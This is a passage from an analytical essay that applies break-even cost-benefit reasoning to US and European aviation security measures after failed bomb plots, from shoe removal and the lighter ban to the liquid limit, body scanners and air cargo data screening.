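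The two analyses look far apart but nearly agree on how often scanners must prevent a disaster to justify their cost. With Stewart and Mueller's average loss of $26 billion and cost of $1.2 billion a year, scanners must prevent one disaster every 22 years, which is within TSA's range. The agreement is a coincidence, since the two analyses use very different costs and losses. With TSA's cost and Stewart and Mueller's average loss, preventing one disaster in 127 years would be enough. With Stewart and Mueller's cost and TSA's loss for the small Boeing, scanners would have to prevent more than one a year.

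### Objections to the arithmetic

TSA argued that terrorism works by spreading fear, and that a calculation based on lives and aircraft leaves out much of the damage. This is a good reason to use a larger L. Stewart and Mueller included psychological and political effects in L. When they doubled its upper limit to $100 billion, the rate needed for 90% confidence was still about 0.9 to 2.1 attacks a year.

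Deterrence is harder to deal with, because nobody sees the attacks that a rule discourages. TSA quoted Morral and Jackson (2009), who noted that a radiation detector at a port could be worth its cost without ever finding a weapon. They are right, and in principle r includes deterrence. But TSA also treated the lack of successful attacks as evidence for scanners. A non-profit group had already pointed out that no successful attack had started from a US airport between September 2001 and the arrival of the first scanners, so the record was the same before and after they arrived.

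A more basic difficulty is that terrorists choose when and how to attack, so their attacks do not have a steady frequency as floods do, and p may itself depend on the rule. Break-even analysis postpones this problem, but somebody still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below p*. The method therefore helps most when p* is extreme. Few people would claim that the United States faces 2.5 otherwise successful shoe bombings a year, so a rule with that threshold fails the test. If the threshold were 5% a year, reasonable people could disagree about whether the real risk exceeds it.

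An analysis can also come too late to affect the decision. By the end of 2014 the scanners had already cost $1.4 billion. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on the proposed regulation from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, called TSA's analysis an attempt to justify a choice the agency had already made. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), writing under the same title, also objected to the secrecy, arguing that an agency can publish a risk analysis without revealing technical details or intelligence. TSA added the break-even figures in response to public comments but did not publish the estimate of r that would have made them informative.

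### The case for measures that people can see

A rule gets no credit in the formula for making people feel safer, unless the analyst includes fear in L. Defenders of visible measures can fairly say that this leaves out a real benefit, because frightened people make dangerous choices. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. A measure that persuaded them to fly would have saved lives even if it never stopped a bomber. Visibility also helps deter attackers, who have no reason to avoid a measure they don't know about. A government that appears to do nothing may also come under pressure to do something harsher.

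A small benefit to each person can justify the rule. In the illustrative calculation, shoe removal costs about 28 cents a passenger. If the average passenger's peace of mind is worth more than that, the rule's benefits exceed its costs even when r is zero.

Schneier has conceded much of this. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward that put electronic tags on newborns to prevent abductions. The United States had had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or roughly 1 in 375,000 births. Schneier thought the tags were mainly there to reassure mothers, and that this justified using them because they were cheap and the mothers were more frightened than the facts warranted. He took the same view of tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which a determined poisoner can defeat, and of the National Guard troops who stood in airports after September 2001 with no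 bullets in their guns. He still considered most security theatre not worthwhile, because it usually costs too much or makes people feel safer than they are.

Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes Schneier's explanation that leaders adopt such measures because a frightened public wants something done. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), by the political scientist Murray Edelman, gives a more troubling account. Edelman asked why the public lost interest after Congress passed regulatory laws, such as the antitrust acts, that did little to change who benefited. He argued that the unorganised public mainly wanted reassurance that the government was dealing with a threat, and that passing the law provided it. Organised groups, such as the regulated companies, wanted money and favourable decisions, and they kept pressing the agencies after everyone else had stopped paying attention.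 On this view, a symbolic measure can do harm by removing the pressure for an effective one.

Whether reassurance helps or harms therefore depends on how people's fear compares with the danger. After Reid's attempt, any one passenger's risk was tiny, so there was a case for calming people. But checkpoints could not detect the explosive in his shoes, so a rule that calmed people could also do harm by giving them less reason to demand better detection.

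The evidence that visible measures reassure people is also thin. Stewart and Mueller found little sign that scanners alone would make travellers feel much safer, and thought they might do the opposite. Inconvenience, like fear, can also lead people to drive instead of fly, and Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that airport security after 2001 led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year in this way. TSA objected that the estimate predated scanners and concerned much broader changes, such as the screening of all checked bags. The objection is sound for scanners, which delay few passengers, but weaker for a rule that delays nearly everyone.

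In 2006 Schneier accepted the sudden restrictions on liquids as prudent, but only as a temporary measure, because some of the plotters might still have been free. A rule that exists for reassurance is also justified only for a time, because calming travellers is worth little once they are no longer frightened, while each passenger still loses the same 20 seconds.

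## Airport rules on shoes, lighters and liquids

Four airport measures followed failed plots to bomb aircraft. Airline staff asked passengers whether they had packed their own bags, and later checkpoint staff made them take off their shoes, confiscated their lighters and limited their liquids. The table scores each measure on the five tests, with dates for the United States.

| | In force | Hindsight | Variants | Chokepoint | Covert testing | Cost |
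|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag questions | 1986–2002 | Doubtful | Fail | Fail | Poor in a press test | Trivial |
| Shoe removal | 2006–2025 | Partial | Fail | Fail | Mostly secret | Too high for the risk |
| Lighter ban | 2005–2007 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Nothing published | Little money, much staff time |
| Liquid limit | Since 2006 | Pass | Partial | Partial | Mostly secret | Fair in 2006, doubtful now |

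### Questions about packing

On 17 April 1986 Ann-Marie Murphy, a pregnant Irish chambermaid, went to London's Heathrow Airport to board a flight to Tel Aviv with the Israeli airline El Al. Her fiancé, Nizar Hindawi, had given her a suitcase with a bomb hidden under a false bottom, without her knowledge. She passed ordinary airport screening. At the gate an El Al officer asked whether she had packed her own bags, then questioned her about the trip. She said she would stay at the Hilton, but she had only £50, less than the price of one night. The officer sent her bag for inspection, and staff found the explosive. This account comes from *Security Theater Now Playing at Your Airport*, a Middle East Forum column that argues for profiling passengers. The column relies on a magazine's reconstruction of the conversation, so the exact words are uncertain.

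American airlines soon had to ask passengers about their bags too, though sources disagree about when. In News On 6's *Carry-on coffee in, security questions may be out at airports* (2002), Billie Vincent, a former security chief at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said the questions began in 1986, after two cases in Europe in which men had tricked their girlfriends into carrying explosives. Business Travel News' *WashingtonWire* (2002) puts the start in 1988, the year of the Lockerbie bombing. The earlier date is more likely, because Vincent ran FAA security in the mid-1980s. James Loy, who headed the TSA in 2002, also told the Senate that the questions were 16 years old (*Senate Hearing 107-1115*).

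American officials copied El Al's questions but not the way it interviewed passengers. El Al's officers used the questions to start a conversation and listened for inconsistent answers. The FAA's list began with five or six questions and shrank to two, and nobody trained check-in staff to follow up. Vincent said that something "very meaningful became essentially irrelevant".

Staff asked passengers whether anyone unknown to them had given them something to carry, and whether their bags had been out of their control since packing. Murphy could truthfully have answered no to the first question, because her fiancé had given her the bag. In *Airport Check In Security Questions*, a forum user called doc (2000) summarised a USA Today report that Vincent had urged the FAA to delete the words "unknown to you". The newspaper's reporters had also listened to check-in staff at four airports and found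 that airlines were not carrying out the procedure properly. Aviation Week's *SAY AGAIN?* reported that Cathal Flynn, another FAA security chief, thought the rules made airlines ask the wrong question.

On 29 August 2002, Loy ended the requirement to ask the questions. TSA (2002) quoted him as saying they "no longer contribute" to safety, which implies that they once had. Two weeks later he told senators that nobody had shown the questions improved security. The later statement fits the evidence better, since the questions could catch only an unwitting carrier, and a bomber who knew about the bomb would lie. Passengers flying to the United States from abroad still heard similar questions until 2016, according to *New Questions Asked by Airport Security* (2016).

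### Shoes

Richard Reid's attempt in December 2001 should not have surprised the authorities. *Air Security and Terrorist Threats* recounts that an FAA memo earlier that month had warned international airports that terrorists might hide bombs in their shoes. Reid had no luggage and only one form of identification. French police questioned him on 21 December for so long that he missed his flight, then let him travel the next day. As with Murphy, the best clues were about the passenger, but nobody in Paris followed them up far enough to find the bomb.

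Saajid Badat, another British man, had a device matching Reid's and was supposed to destroy a different airliner, but he changed his mind. British police arrested him in 2003 and found the explosive in his home. Al-Qaeda had therefore planned to use the method at least twice, which weakens the argument that the shoe rule was an overreaction to one man.

The TSA and the airlines at first only asked passengers to take off their shoes, then made it mandatory in August 2006. Jeff Price, an aviation security expert quoted in Fox 32 Chicago's *Inside the shoe bomb plot that changed airport security*, explained that metal detectors worked badly near the floor and could not detect explosives at all, so staff had people take off whatever the machines could not check. That is a good reason for the rule, but it does little to explain the timing, since the detectors had been just as limited in 2002.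 By August 2006, however, British police had broken up a plot to use liquid explosives. The plot did not involve shoes, but it made officials willing to impose a measure that was already in partial use.

The shoe rule made passengers put their shoes through the X-ray machine, where a screener might notice something odd. A similar check in Paris might have stopped Reid, but the American rule applied only at American airports. The rule did nothing to detect explosives elsewhere on the body, where the Detroit bomber carried his in 2009. On the illustrative figures used earlier, it was worth its cost only if shoe bombers would otherwise succeed about once every two years.

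Price defended the rule as a deterrent. Comparing it to home security, he said the goal was to make would-be attackers "go somewhere else". That means displacing attackers, so the benefit depends on where they go. The absence of later shoe bombings is weak evidence of deterrence, because most other countries never made every passenger remove their shoes and had no shoe bombings either.

The TSA relaxed the rule in stages. In 2011 and 2012 it let young children, passengers aged 75 and over and members of PreCheck, its programme for pre-vetted travellers, keep their shoes on. Meanwhile airports were replacing metal detectors with body scanners, which can detect non-metallic objects from head to toe. In 2025 Price estimated that airports had installed 700 to 800 scanners and said installation was continuing.

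Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the requirement to remove shoes on 8 July 2025, though officers can still check the shoes of passengers who need extra screening. The department said the change would shorten waits and make travellers happier. Price suspected that it had also considered how rarely screeners found anything in shoes, since most prohibited items turn up in pockets and bags. If so, officials could have acted on the same evidence years earlier, at least at checkpoints that already had scanners.

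### Lighters

Congress ordered the lighter ban in December 2004, three years after Reid's flight, as part of a law reforming the intelligence agencies. The ban did not cover matches, which Reid had used. CBS News reported that lawmakers worried he might have succeeded with a lighter.

Banning lighters while allowing matches could push bombers towards a less reliable way to light a fuse, but this helps only if matches usually fail and bombers have nothing else to use. Matches failed for Reid, but one bomber's difficulties cannot establish that they usually fail. Kip Hawley, who headed the TSA from 2005, said that other everyday items were just as likely to set off a bomb, according to Government Executive's *TSA Lightens Up on Lighters* (2007). He called confiscating lighters "security theater".

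The law named only butane lighters, but the TSA banned all lighters from April 2005 because screeners could not easily tell the types apart. Screeners were soon collecting about 30,000 lighters a day, roughly 80% of all prohibited items they took from passengers, according to American City & County's *Banned lighters may be flying high again*. In July 2007 they were still collecting more than 22,000 a day, or about eight million a year. Disposing of them cost $4.3 million in 2006, about 50 cents a lighter. More importantly, searching for lighters took screeners' attention away from looking for bombs.

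In October 2006 Congress allowed the TSA to stop enforcing the ban if its head decided that lighters were not a significant threat. AviationPros' *Lift Ban on Lighters, TSA Chief Urges* reported that Senator Ron Wyden, an author of the ban, said the agency had to show that lifting it would make the country safer. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to lift the ban, although Congress had never shown that the ban made anyone safer. When the TSA announced the change on 20 July 2007, it said it wanted to concentrate resources on detecting explosives and noted that no other country had banned lighters from carry-on bags (TSA, 2007). Passengers could carry ordinary lighters again from 4 August. Torch lighters, which produce a hotter flame, remained banned.

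The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the decision the following year. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Suspension of the Butane Lighter Ban Onboard Commercial Aircraft* (2008) found that TSA's threat assessments supported it. Nine of the 12 industry representatives and experts GAO interviewed agreed with the change and generally saw no difference between lighters and matches. Two disagreed, and one of them said a hijacker could start a fire as a diversion.

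But GAO could not confirm that the change had improved screening. The number of surrendered lighters fell by about 98%, as expected when a ban ends. Screeners also seemed to get better at finding bomb parts, but they had received new training and equipment around the same time. TSA admitted that it had never analysed whether dropping the ban would free up screeners' time. In the year after the change, passengers used lighters disruptively in seven incidents, and nobody used one to set off a bomb. That record is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because nobody had done so on an American flight before the ban began, either.

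The TSA suspended enforcement of the lighter ban after 28 months but did not repeal it. The ban was the only one of the four measures that Congress wrote into law, and it was the shortest-lived.

### The liquid bomb plot

British police and the domestic intelligence service, MI5, had watched a group of men in London for months before August 2006. Officers secretly installed recording equipment in a flat the group was using, and it showed two of the men working on devices made to look like soft drinks. On 9 August Pakistani police arrested a man connected to the group. British police feared that the arrest would alert the others, and they detained about two dozen people that night. The plotters had meant to carry liquid explosives onto at least seven airliners bound for North America, but they had not yet bought tickets, so airport screening played no part in stopping them.

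The next morning Britain banned almost all hand luggage. Schneier's *New Airline Security Rules* reproduces the British rules, which let passengers carry a few essentials in a plastic bag, such as wallets, travel documents and spectacles without their cases, and required parents to taste their babies' milk in front of staff. The United States allowed hand luggage but banned nearly all liquids and gels, although both governments had the same intelligence. They may have chosen different measures partly because Britain was less sure whether other plotters were still free inside the country.

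Neither ban could last long, since passengers need medicine, toiletries and something to drink. In late September the TSA began to allow containers of up to three ounces in one clear quart-sized bag. It said the FBI and other laboratories had tested liquid explosives and found that travel-size amounts did not pose a real threat. The European Union, which then included Britain, adopted a 100 ml limit in November. By July 2007, 59 countries had adopted the American standard, according to the TSA. The United States later raised its limit to 3.4 ounces, or 100 ml.

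### Whether the bombs would have worked

In 2006 some chemists and journalists doubted that anyone could make a liquid bomb on an aircraft. Skeptic's *Why Airport Rules (Almost) Never Change* says the attack could have succeeded but cites no test. The plotters' trials provide better evidence, because jurors in London watched film of government scientists exploding devices they had built to the plotters' design. These laboratory tests showed that the design could explode, but not whether several men could each have prepared a device on board without anyone noticing.

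The defendants said they had planned only a publicity stunt. In 2008 the first jury convicted three of them of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had meant to attack aircraft. In 2009 a second jury found that they had.

An earlier case also suggests that the threat was real. Ramzi Yousef's deadly test bomb of December 1994 contained a liquid explosive, and airport security had failed to find it. Officials in 2006 therefore knew of a recent plot, a working design and a previous death, but ordinary checkpoints had no machine that could tell a dangerous liquid from a harmless one.

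This is the strongest case for the liquids limit, and it is much better than the case for confiscating lighters. The limit passes the hindsight test because it would have kept the plotters' drinks bottles off the aircraft. It also applies to any liquid explosive, whatever the container. But it does nothing about solid explosives, including those that Reid and the Detroit bomber carried, so it covers only part of the chokepoint.

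### Was the limit worth its cost?

The break-even formula shows why the 2006 plot justified more inconvenience than Reid's. These inputs are illustrative, like those for shoes. Suppose the limit costs each of 900 million passengers a year 50 cents in time, discarded items and drinks bought after the checkpoint. C is then $450 million. Suppose that a successful attack destroys seven airliners at $5 billion each, so L is $35 billion, and that the limit stops half of these attacks. Then:

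p* = $450 million / ($35 billion × 0.5) = 0.026 a year

The limit is worth its cost if, without it, such an attack would succeed at least once every 39 years. If an attack would destroy only one aircraft, it would have to succeed more than once every six years. The case for the limit therefore depends heavily on how likely a coordinated attack is.

Police uncovered two such plots in less than 12 years, in Manila in 1995 and London in 2006. At that rate, the limit would pay for itself if about one plot in seven would otherwise have succeeded. This estimate favors the limit, because the period starts with one plot and ends with the other, and because police stopped both without the limit's help. If 80% of the plotters switched to an equally destructive method, the limit would break even only if an attack would otherwise succeed about once in eight years. A reasonable person could still have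 supported the limit in 2006, which is hard to say of the lighter ban.

### Where the limit stands in late 2026

Whether a passenger can carry a bottle of water through security now depends mainly on the airport, because some airports use a new kind of scanner that can help identify liquids inside a bag. These scanners use computed tomography (CT), the three-dimensional X-ray technique that hospitals use.

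The 3.4-ounce limit is still in force in the United States. On 9 September 2026, officials said that some PreCheck members might soon be able to bring full water bottles through checkpoints, but the TSA was not ready to drop its other liquid restrictions (CBS News, *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*, 2026). Eight days later, *TSA's Annoying Water Bottle Policy Might Finally Come To An End* (Conard, 2026) reported that certain travellers at some airports could already do so.

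**European Union.** Airports may drop the 100 ml limit if they have approved scanners, but many have not dropped it. Dublin lifted it in September 2025. Shannon followed on 7 September 2026 (Claffey, 2026, *Shannon Airport ends 100ml liquid limit for passenger hand luggage*) and now allows containers of up to two litres. It had installed its scanners in 2021 (Corry, 2026, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*). Switzerland is outside the EU but applies its aviation security rules, and Zurich Airport made the same change in June 2026 after fitting scanners on all 26 of its lanes.

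In the United Kingdom, too, the rule depends on the airport. Heathrow has allowed containers of up to two litres since January 2026, after spending about $1.35 billion on its upgrade, while other airports still apply the 100 ml limit. Jersey, a self-governing island that is not part of the UK, has also kept the limit. On its twentieth anniversary, Jersey's airport said it had no specific plans to end it (Innes, 2026, *'Temporary' security restriction remains in force at Jersey Airport*).

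Several British and European airports relaxed the 100ml liquid limit and then restored it in 2024. Schiphol and two other Dutch airports did so that September to follow new European Commission guidelines, not because the threat had changed (Adams, 2024, *Schiphol, Rotterdam The Hague, and Eindhoven Airports Reinstate 100ml Liquid Limit*). Skeptic attributes the EU's reversal to problems with standards and certification. Passengers found this absurd, but if regulators doubted that the scanners could judge large containers reliably, restoring the limit was the careful choice.

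### Whether the defence justifies twenty years

The argument for the limit depends on a gap in detection, so it can justify the rule only while that gap remains. European officials accepted this early, and in 2010 the EU adopted a plan to lift the restrictions by April 2013, when airports would screen all liquids instead. It dropped that deadline because airports were not ready, and in 2014 it began by screening only certain items, such as medicines and duty-free purchases.

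Better scanners are expensive, so they do not settle on their own whether to keep the liquid limit. About 84 million passengers a year use Heathrow, and roughly half of them are departing. If its upgrade lasts ten years, it costs about $3 per departing passenger, six times the 50 cents assumed for the limit. Other benefits must therefore justify most of the cost, such as finding solid explosives and letting passengers leave laptops in their bags. An airport with few passengers and no such scanner may still have good reason to keep the limit.

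Applying the limit to everyone for so long is much harder to defend. Australia allows larger containers on domestic flights, which it considers lower-risk. The United States applies its limit to domestic flights too, including flights between small towns that no known liquid bomb plot has targeted. The TSA has also been inconsistent, since it let PreCheck members keep their shoes on from 2011 but began to consider letting them carry a bottle of water through security only in 2026.

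## Body scanners after the 2009 plot and cargo data after the 2010 plot

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen, tried twice in ten months to destroy aircraft bound for the United States. After the first attempt failed, in December 2009, the TSA rushed to install body scanners. After the second failed, in October 2010, American officials began checking data on air freight before airlines loaded it. The group, the type of target and the administration in Washington were the same both times, so the two cases make a better comparison than most pairs of plots.

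### Warnings that nobody put together

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam as it approached Detroit. The device burned but did not explode. The Senate Intelligence Committee later identified 14 government failures and concluded that only the faulty bomb had prevented the attack, according to Government Executive's *Senate probe finds 14 failures in Christmas bomb attempt* (2010).

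The government already had most of the useful information. Abdulmutallab's father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee said in a joint statement that officials had disregarded the father's warning, that CIA material and intercepted communications had not reached the right places, and that the no-fly list was too limited. In a passage quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, GAO found that agencies had never nominated Abdulmutallab for the terrorist watchlist. GAO added that the agencies screening travellers did not check every record on that list. The Daily Herald reported that one reason for the lapses was that analysts had considered the group behind the plot a threat inside Yemen but not to the United States.

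These findings showed a need for changes inside the intelligence agencies, and the government made some. It assigned a team of analysts to pursue threat leads, though the director of national intelligence warned that barriers to sharing information remained. For a few days, passengers on flights to the United States also had to stay seated for the last hour, because Abdulmutallab had acted shortly before landing. The government's expensive and lasting response was at airport checkpoints.

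### The rush to buy scanners

In January 2010 GAO told Congress that body scanners were among ten screening technologies the TSA had been researching, developing or installing since its creation. Before the plot only 40 scanners were in use, at 19 airports, mainly as an alternative to a pat-down, according to Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*. The TSA had planned to install 878 by 2014, but it soon raised the target to 1,800 and made scanners a main method of screening. GAO estimated that the programme would cost about $3 billion over eight years, according to Security Magazine's *GAO Questions Effectiveness of Body Scanners, Cost-to-benefit Payout* (2010).

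GAO doubted that the scanners would have found the bomb. The TSA had not assessed how an attacker might get an object past them or finished a cost-benefit analysis. GAO also reminded Congress of the TSA's trouble with an earlier checkpoint technology. The fast rollout then created another problem. According to Defense Daily, a GAO official told Congress that some airports hardly used the machines after receiving them.

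American checkpoint rules did not apply in Amsterdam, but within a week of the 2009 plot the Dutch government announced that it would scan passengers flying to the United States, so the scanners' reach was wider than the TSA's own purchases suggest. The scanners also cover more variants of an attack than the shoe rule does. It is harder to determine how often checkpoints equipped with them stop a concealed weapon.

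### What the covert tests measured

ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas et al., 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

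Seventy attempts are enough to rule out bad luck as the explanation. If each attempt had the same chance of detection, that chance was probably no higher than about 12%. Based on Stewart and Mueller's average cost and loss figures, a scanner that stopped 5% of otherwise successful bombers would pay for itself only if there were nearly one such bomber a year.

But the tests covered whole checkpoints, so they don't show how much of the failure was due to the scanners. Inspector General John Roth blamed technology, TSA procedures and human error, in testimony quoted by 50SkyShades. Roth (2015) told a House committee that he could not say more in public because the TSA had classified the results.

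Later evidence showed some improvement at most. In another round of tests two years later, the failure rate was around 80%, according to a source quoted in International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The TSA's internal tests had shown better results. The Council on Foreign Relations highlighted a GAO finding that screeners found prohibited items much more often when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. In October 2023, nearly 14 years after the plot, the TSA was still developing a way to check whether scanners get worse at detection over time, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

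### Printers from Yemen

The group's second plot used no passengers. In October 2010 it shipped two printers containing bombs from Yemen, addressed to Jewish organisations in Chicago. Saudi intelligence learned of the plan and passed on a warning, and officials intercepted one parcel in Dubai and the other at East Midlands Airport in England. By then the parcels had travelled on several flights. The first search at East Midlands found nothing, and police looked again only after officials in Dubai had found the other bomb. Without the tip, ordinary screening would probably have missed both.

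The weakness that American officials chose to address was one of timing. Airlines already had to send customs data on their freight, but on long flights the deadline was four hours before landing. An aircraft could be over the Atlantic before anyone in Washington knew what was in its hold. In December 2010, within two months of the plot, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the TSA started a voluntary pilot scheme called Air Cargo Advance Screening, in which carriers sent part of the same data before loading. It works as follows:

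1. The airline, or the freight company that arranged the shipment, sends CBP six facts: the air waybill number, the sender's name and address, the recipient's name and address, a description of the goods, the number of pieces and the weight.
2. A computer system compares these facts with intelligence and law-enforcement records, and picks out shipments for an officer to review.
3. The officer clears the shipment, asks for better information, orders closer screening, or forbids the airline to load it.
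4. The airline must settle any query and complete any extra screening before the aircraft leaves.

The last of the officer's options applies when the data and other intelligence indicate a bomb. Carriers must therefore give CBP a telephone number that someone answers at all hours.

A rule requiring data from every shipper applies to any bomb sent as freight, whatever its design. CBP later cited the printers as an example of the odd pairings it looks for, since the senders had shipped them from the Middle East to synagogues and addressed them to historical figures. CBP made that judgement in hindsight, and an officer in 2010 might have missed the pattern, but a person reading the data could at least notice a parcel going from Yemen to a Chicago synagogue.

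### From pilot to compulsory rule

By 2015 the pilot had 32 participants, who sent about 81 million filings that year. CBP counted roughly 89 million shipments that a compulsory scheme would cover, so volunteers were already reporting most of these shipments. Five express carriers accounted for 94% of the filings. The gap was among other carriers, including passenger airlines, only 11 of which took part out of about 129, although their flights carried hundreds of people.

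U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) made the scheme compulsory in June 2018. In *Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2018), CBP explained that some voluntary participants sent data late or let aircraft leave with queries unresolved, and that it could not penalise them. The rule set damages of $5,000 for each violation. Four months later Congress passed a law requiring such a programme, which made the measure harder to drop.

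The scheme was cheap because the airlines already held the data. CBP put the cost at $25 million to $26 million a year from 2011 to 2027. To break even, the scheme would have to prevent one attack every eight months at CBP's lowest estimate of the damage, or one every 90 to 94 years at its highest. The lowest estimate implies a loss of only about $17 million, which must be for a freighter with a small crew. If an attack instead destroyed a passenger aircraft and caused the losses the TSA assumed for scanners, the scheme would need to prevent one every 42 to 185 years, about an eighth as often as the scanners would.

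That comparison covers only cost, not whether the scheme finds bombs. By June 2018 CBP had never ordered an airline not to load a shipment. It said it had found a significant number of shipments with possible ties to terrorism and sent them for closer screening, but it did not publish how many there were or how many turned out to be harmless. No covert test results have leaked either. Almost all the evidence that the scheme works comes from the agency that runs it.

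### The parcels of 2024

In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at a DHL hub in Leipzig, a DHL warehouse near Birmingham and a transport company in Poland. The Leipzig parcel was on the ground only because its connecting flight was late, according to ABC News' *Western officials suspect Russia was behind a plot to put incendiary packages*. Air Cargo News reported that the parcel that burned near Birmingham had already flown into Britain. Western officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

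Whether these were foiled attempts depends on what the senders wanted. Polish prosecutors believed they were testing a route for parcels that would later go to the United States and Canada. If so, the fires may have succeeded as tests for a later attack.

The American scheme could not have stopped them, because it covers only aircraft bound for the United States. The European Union has a similar system for goods entering from outside, but it does not screen parcels moving between member states. Six facts about a shipment also reveal little when the sender is a newly recruited stranger who hands over a parcel at a counter. Several of those involved appeared to be "disposable" agents with no official position in Russian intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN to boost air parcel security a year after DHL depot explosions* (2025).

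The TSA responded with two emergency orders to airlines flying to the United States. *The Transportation Security Administration's Response to the Cargo and Mail Security Threat* (2025), a US paper for a conference of aviation regulators, describes both orders. One required more data about each shipment. The other required extra security measures for certain parcels from people with no established business relationship with the carrier or its agent. The TSA let the second order lapse in May 2025, after airlines reported difficulty applying it, and reissued its measures as advice.

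U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) made the extra data compulsory in November 2025. Airlines must now send the recipient's telephone number and email address, the place where the shipment was packed or collected, and the party that will physically receive it. If no approved body has certified the shipper as trustworthy, they must send more, which can include how often the customer ships, the network address of the device that made the booking, and identity details for someone who walks in with a parcel.

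These additions respond directly to the anonymous sender and leave the six original facts in place. CBP estimated their cost at $117 million to $119 million a year, more than four times that of the original scheme. Based on the TSA's loss figures for a passenger aircraft, they would have to prevent one attack every 9 to 41 years to justify that cost. CBP also acknowledged that collecting network addresses raised privacy concerns, which the original data hardly did.

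CBP issued the rule without first seeking public comment, saying the threat was too urgent. It then promised a year of lenient enforcement, and on 10 August 2026 it extended that period to 1 May 2027, according to GHY's *Enhanced ACAS Enforcement Extended Through May 1, 2027* (2026). The delay weakens the case for skipping comment, though it did not leave aircraft unprotected, because the TSA's order covered part of the interval.

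Other gaps remain. The TSA told the aviation regulators that governments needed better equipment for detecting incendiary devices, because inspectors can use data only to choose which parcels to examine. It also said that mail needed more work. In August 2025 the UN agencies for civil aviation and postal services announced a joint strategy on airmail security.

### Why the responses differed

| | December 2009 | October 2010 |
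|---|---|---|
| What stopped the plot | A faulty bomb | A tip from foreign intelligence |
| Who held useful data beforehand | US agencies, in separate places | Freight carriers |
| What was ready | Scanners in development | An existing customs data system |
| Do passengers see the measure? | Yes | No |
| Official yearly cost | $205 million | $25–26 million |
| Results of covert tests | Poor, in leaked reports | None published |

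Officials had a ready-made measure both times, so the difference depended more on the kind of measure. The scanner was a product the government could buy and install, whereas the cargo scheme only moved an existing deadline forward.

The idea that officials learned from whatever had stopped each plot fits 2010 better than 2009. In 2010, officials found the bombs through shared intelligence, and the response gave analysts more information to work with. After the 2009 plot, every review pointed to intelligence, but the government still spent most heavily on the checkpoint, where the bomb had visibly got through.

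A more convincing explanation is who held the data. In 2010 private carriers held it, so a government could solve the problem by requiring them to submit it sooner. In 2009 the government already had the information it needed but failed to use it. Regulating airlines or passengers could not correct that failure, and the public would not see a reform of watchlists. Agencies may therefore tend to write rules for others when they themselves were at fault.

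The people burdened by the rules also had different amounts of influence. By law, CBP must consult the freight industry and weigh the effect of its rules on the flow of commerce. It spent years adjusting the data requirements to what carriers could supply. Airline passengers had no such protection, and the TSA sought public comment on scanners only after a court ordered it to. Visibility probably strengthened this effect, since nervous passengers had to be persuaded to keep flying, while few people worried about parcels on their plane.

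Two cases with at least four differences between them are too few to show how much each difference contributed. The cases are also not independent. CBP reported that, in material published after the printer plot, the group said it had turned to freight because passenger screening tightened after the Detroit attempt. If that is true, the second plot is an example of displacement that the first response helped to cause. But the group could have been rationalising, and most American airports still had no scanners in October 2010.

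Part of the 2010 response was also misdirected. In November the American government banned printer cartridges weighing more than 16 ounces from passengers' bags, although the bombs had travelled as freight. Each plot therefore led to a rule that copied a detail of the attack, but in 2010 that rule imposed little burden and the main effort went into other measures.

### The attackers' gain from an expensive response

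The group's English-language magazine presented the printer plot as a success. It argued that the failure to destroy any aircraft did not matter, because the operation had been cheap and Western governments would have to spend enormous sums in response.

There is good reason to distrust this. The group had built working bombs and sent them on aircraft, which is a strange way to cause only an expensive scare, and any organisation has a motive to claim that a failure was planned. The argument is also too broad, because it would make every security measure a victory for the attacker, including a scheme that costs $26 million a year and might save an airliner.

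But the economic point behind the boast still holds. CBP wrote in 2025 that unsuccessful attacks can disrupt supply chains much as successful ones do. After the parcel fires, Korean Air's cargo arm stopped selling space on its American routes from Europe, the former Soviet states and the Middle East until mid-November 2024, according to Noatum Logistics' *North America tightens air cargo security amid European threats*. The airline was responding to a TSA order, though no aircraft had been lost.

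If costly reactions encourage further attempts, the break-even calculation should include them. Let k be the number of extra attempts a year that the reaction encourages, and H the average harm from each. The rule is then worth having only if

p × L × r > C + k × H

Suppose that spending on scanners encouraged one extra attempt every ten years, so k is 0.1 a year. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of destroying an aircraft, and that loss came to $5 billion including the lives on board, the expected loss per attempt, H, would be $500 million. k × H would then be $50 million a year, which adds about a quarter to the TSA's yearly cost of $205 million. These inputs are illustrative, and k may well be zero for a group that would attack regardless.

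The disruption that security measures cause is more likely to have some value to a government that uses sabotage to pressure its opponents, as officials believe Russia did in 2024, because disruption may be a large part of what it wants. To such an attacker, how long an emergency measure lasts matters as much as its yearly cost. The TSA's order on unfamiliar shippers lasted only until May 2025.

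## Controls on chemicals and pathogens

Airport screening burdens everyone who flies, because officers cannot tell beforehand which passenger has a bomb. Controls on chemicals and pathogens act earlier and apply to people who buy, sell or store materials an attacker would need, so most of the public never encounters them. They also protect many targets at once, since a bomber needs ingredients whether the target is a train or a stadium. But attackers may find a substitute, or a seller who does not know the rules.

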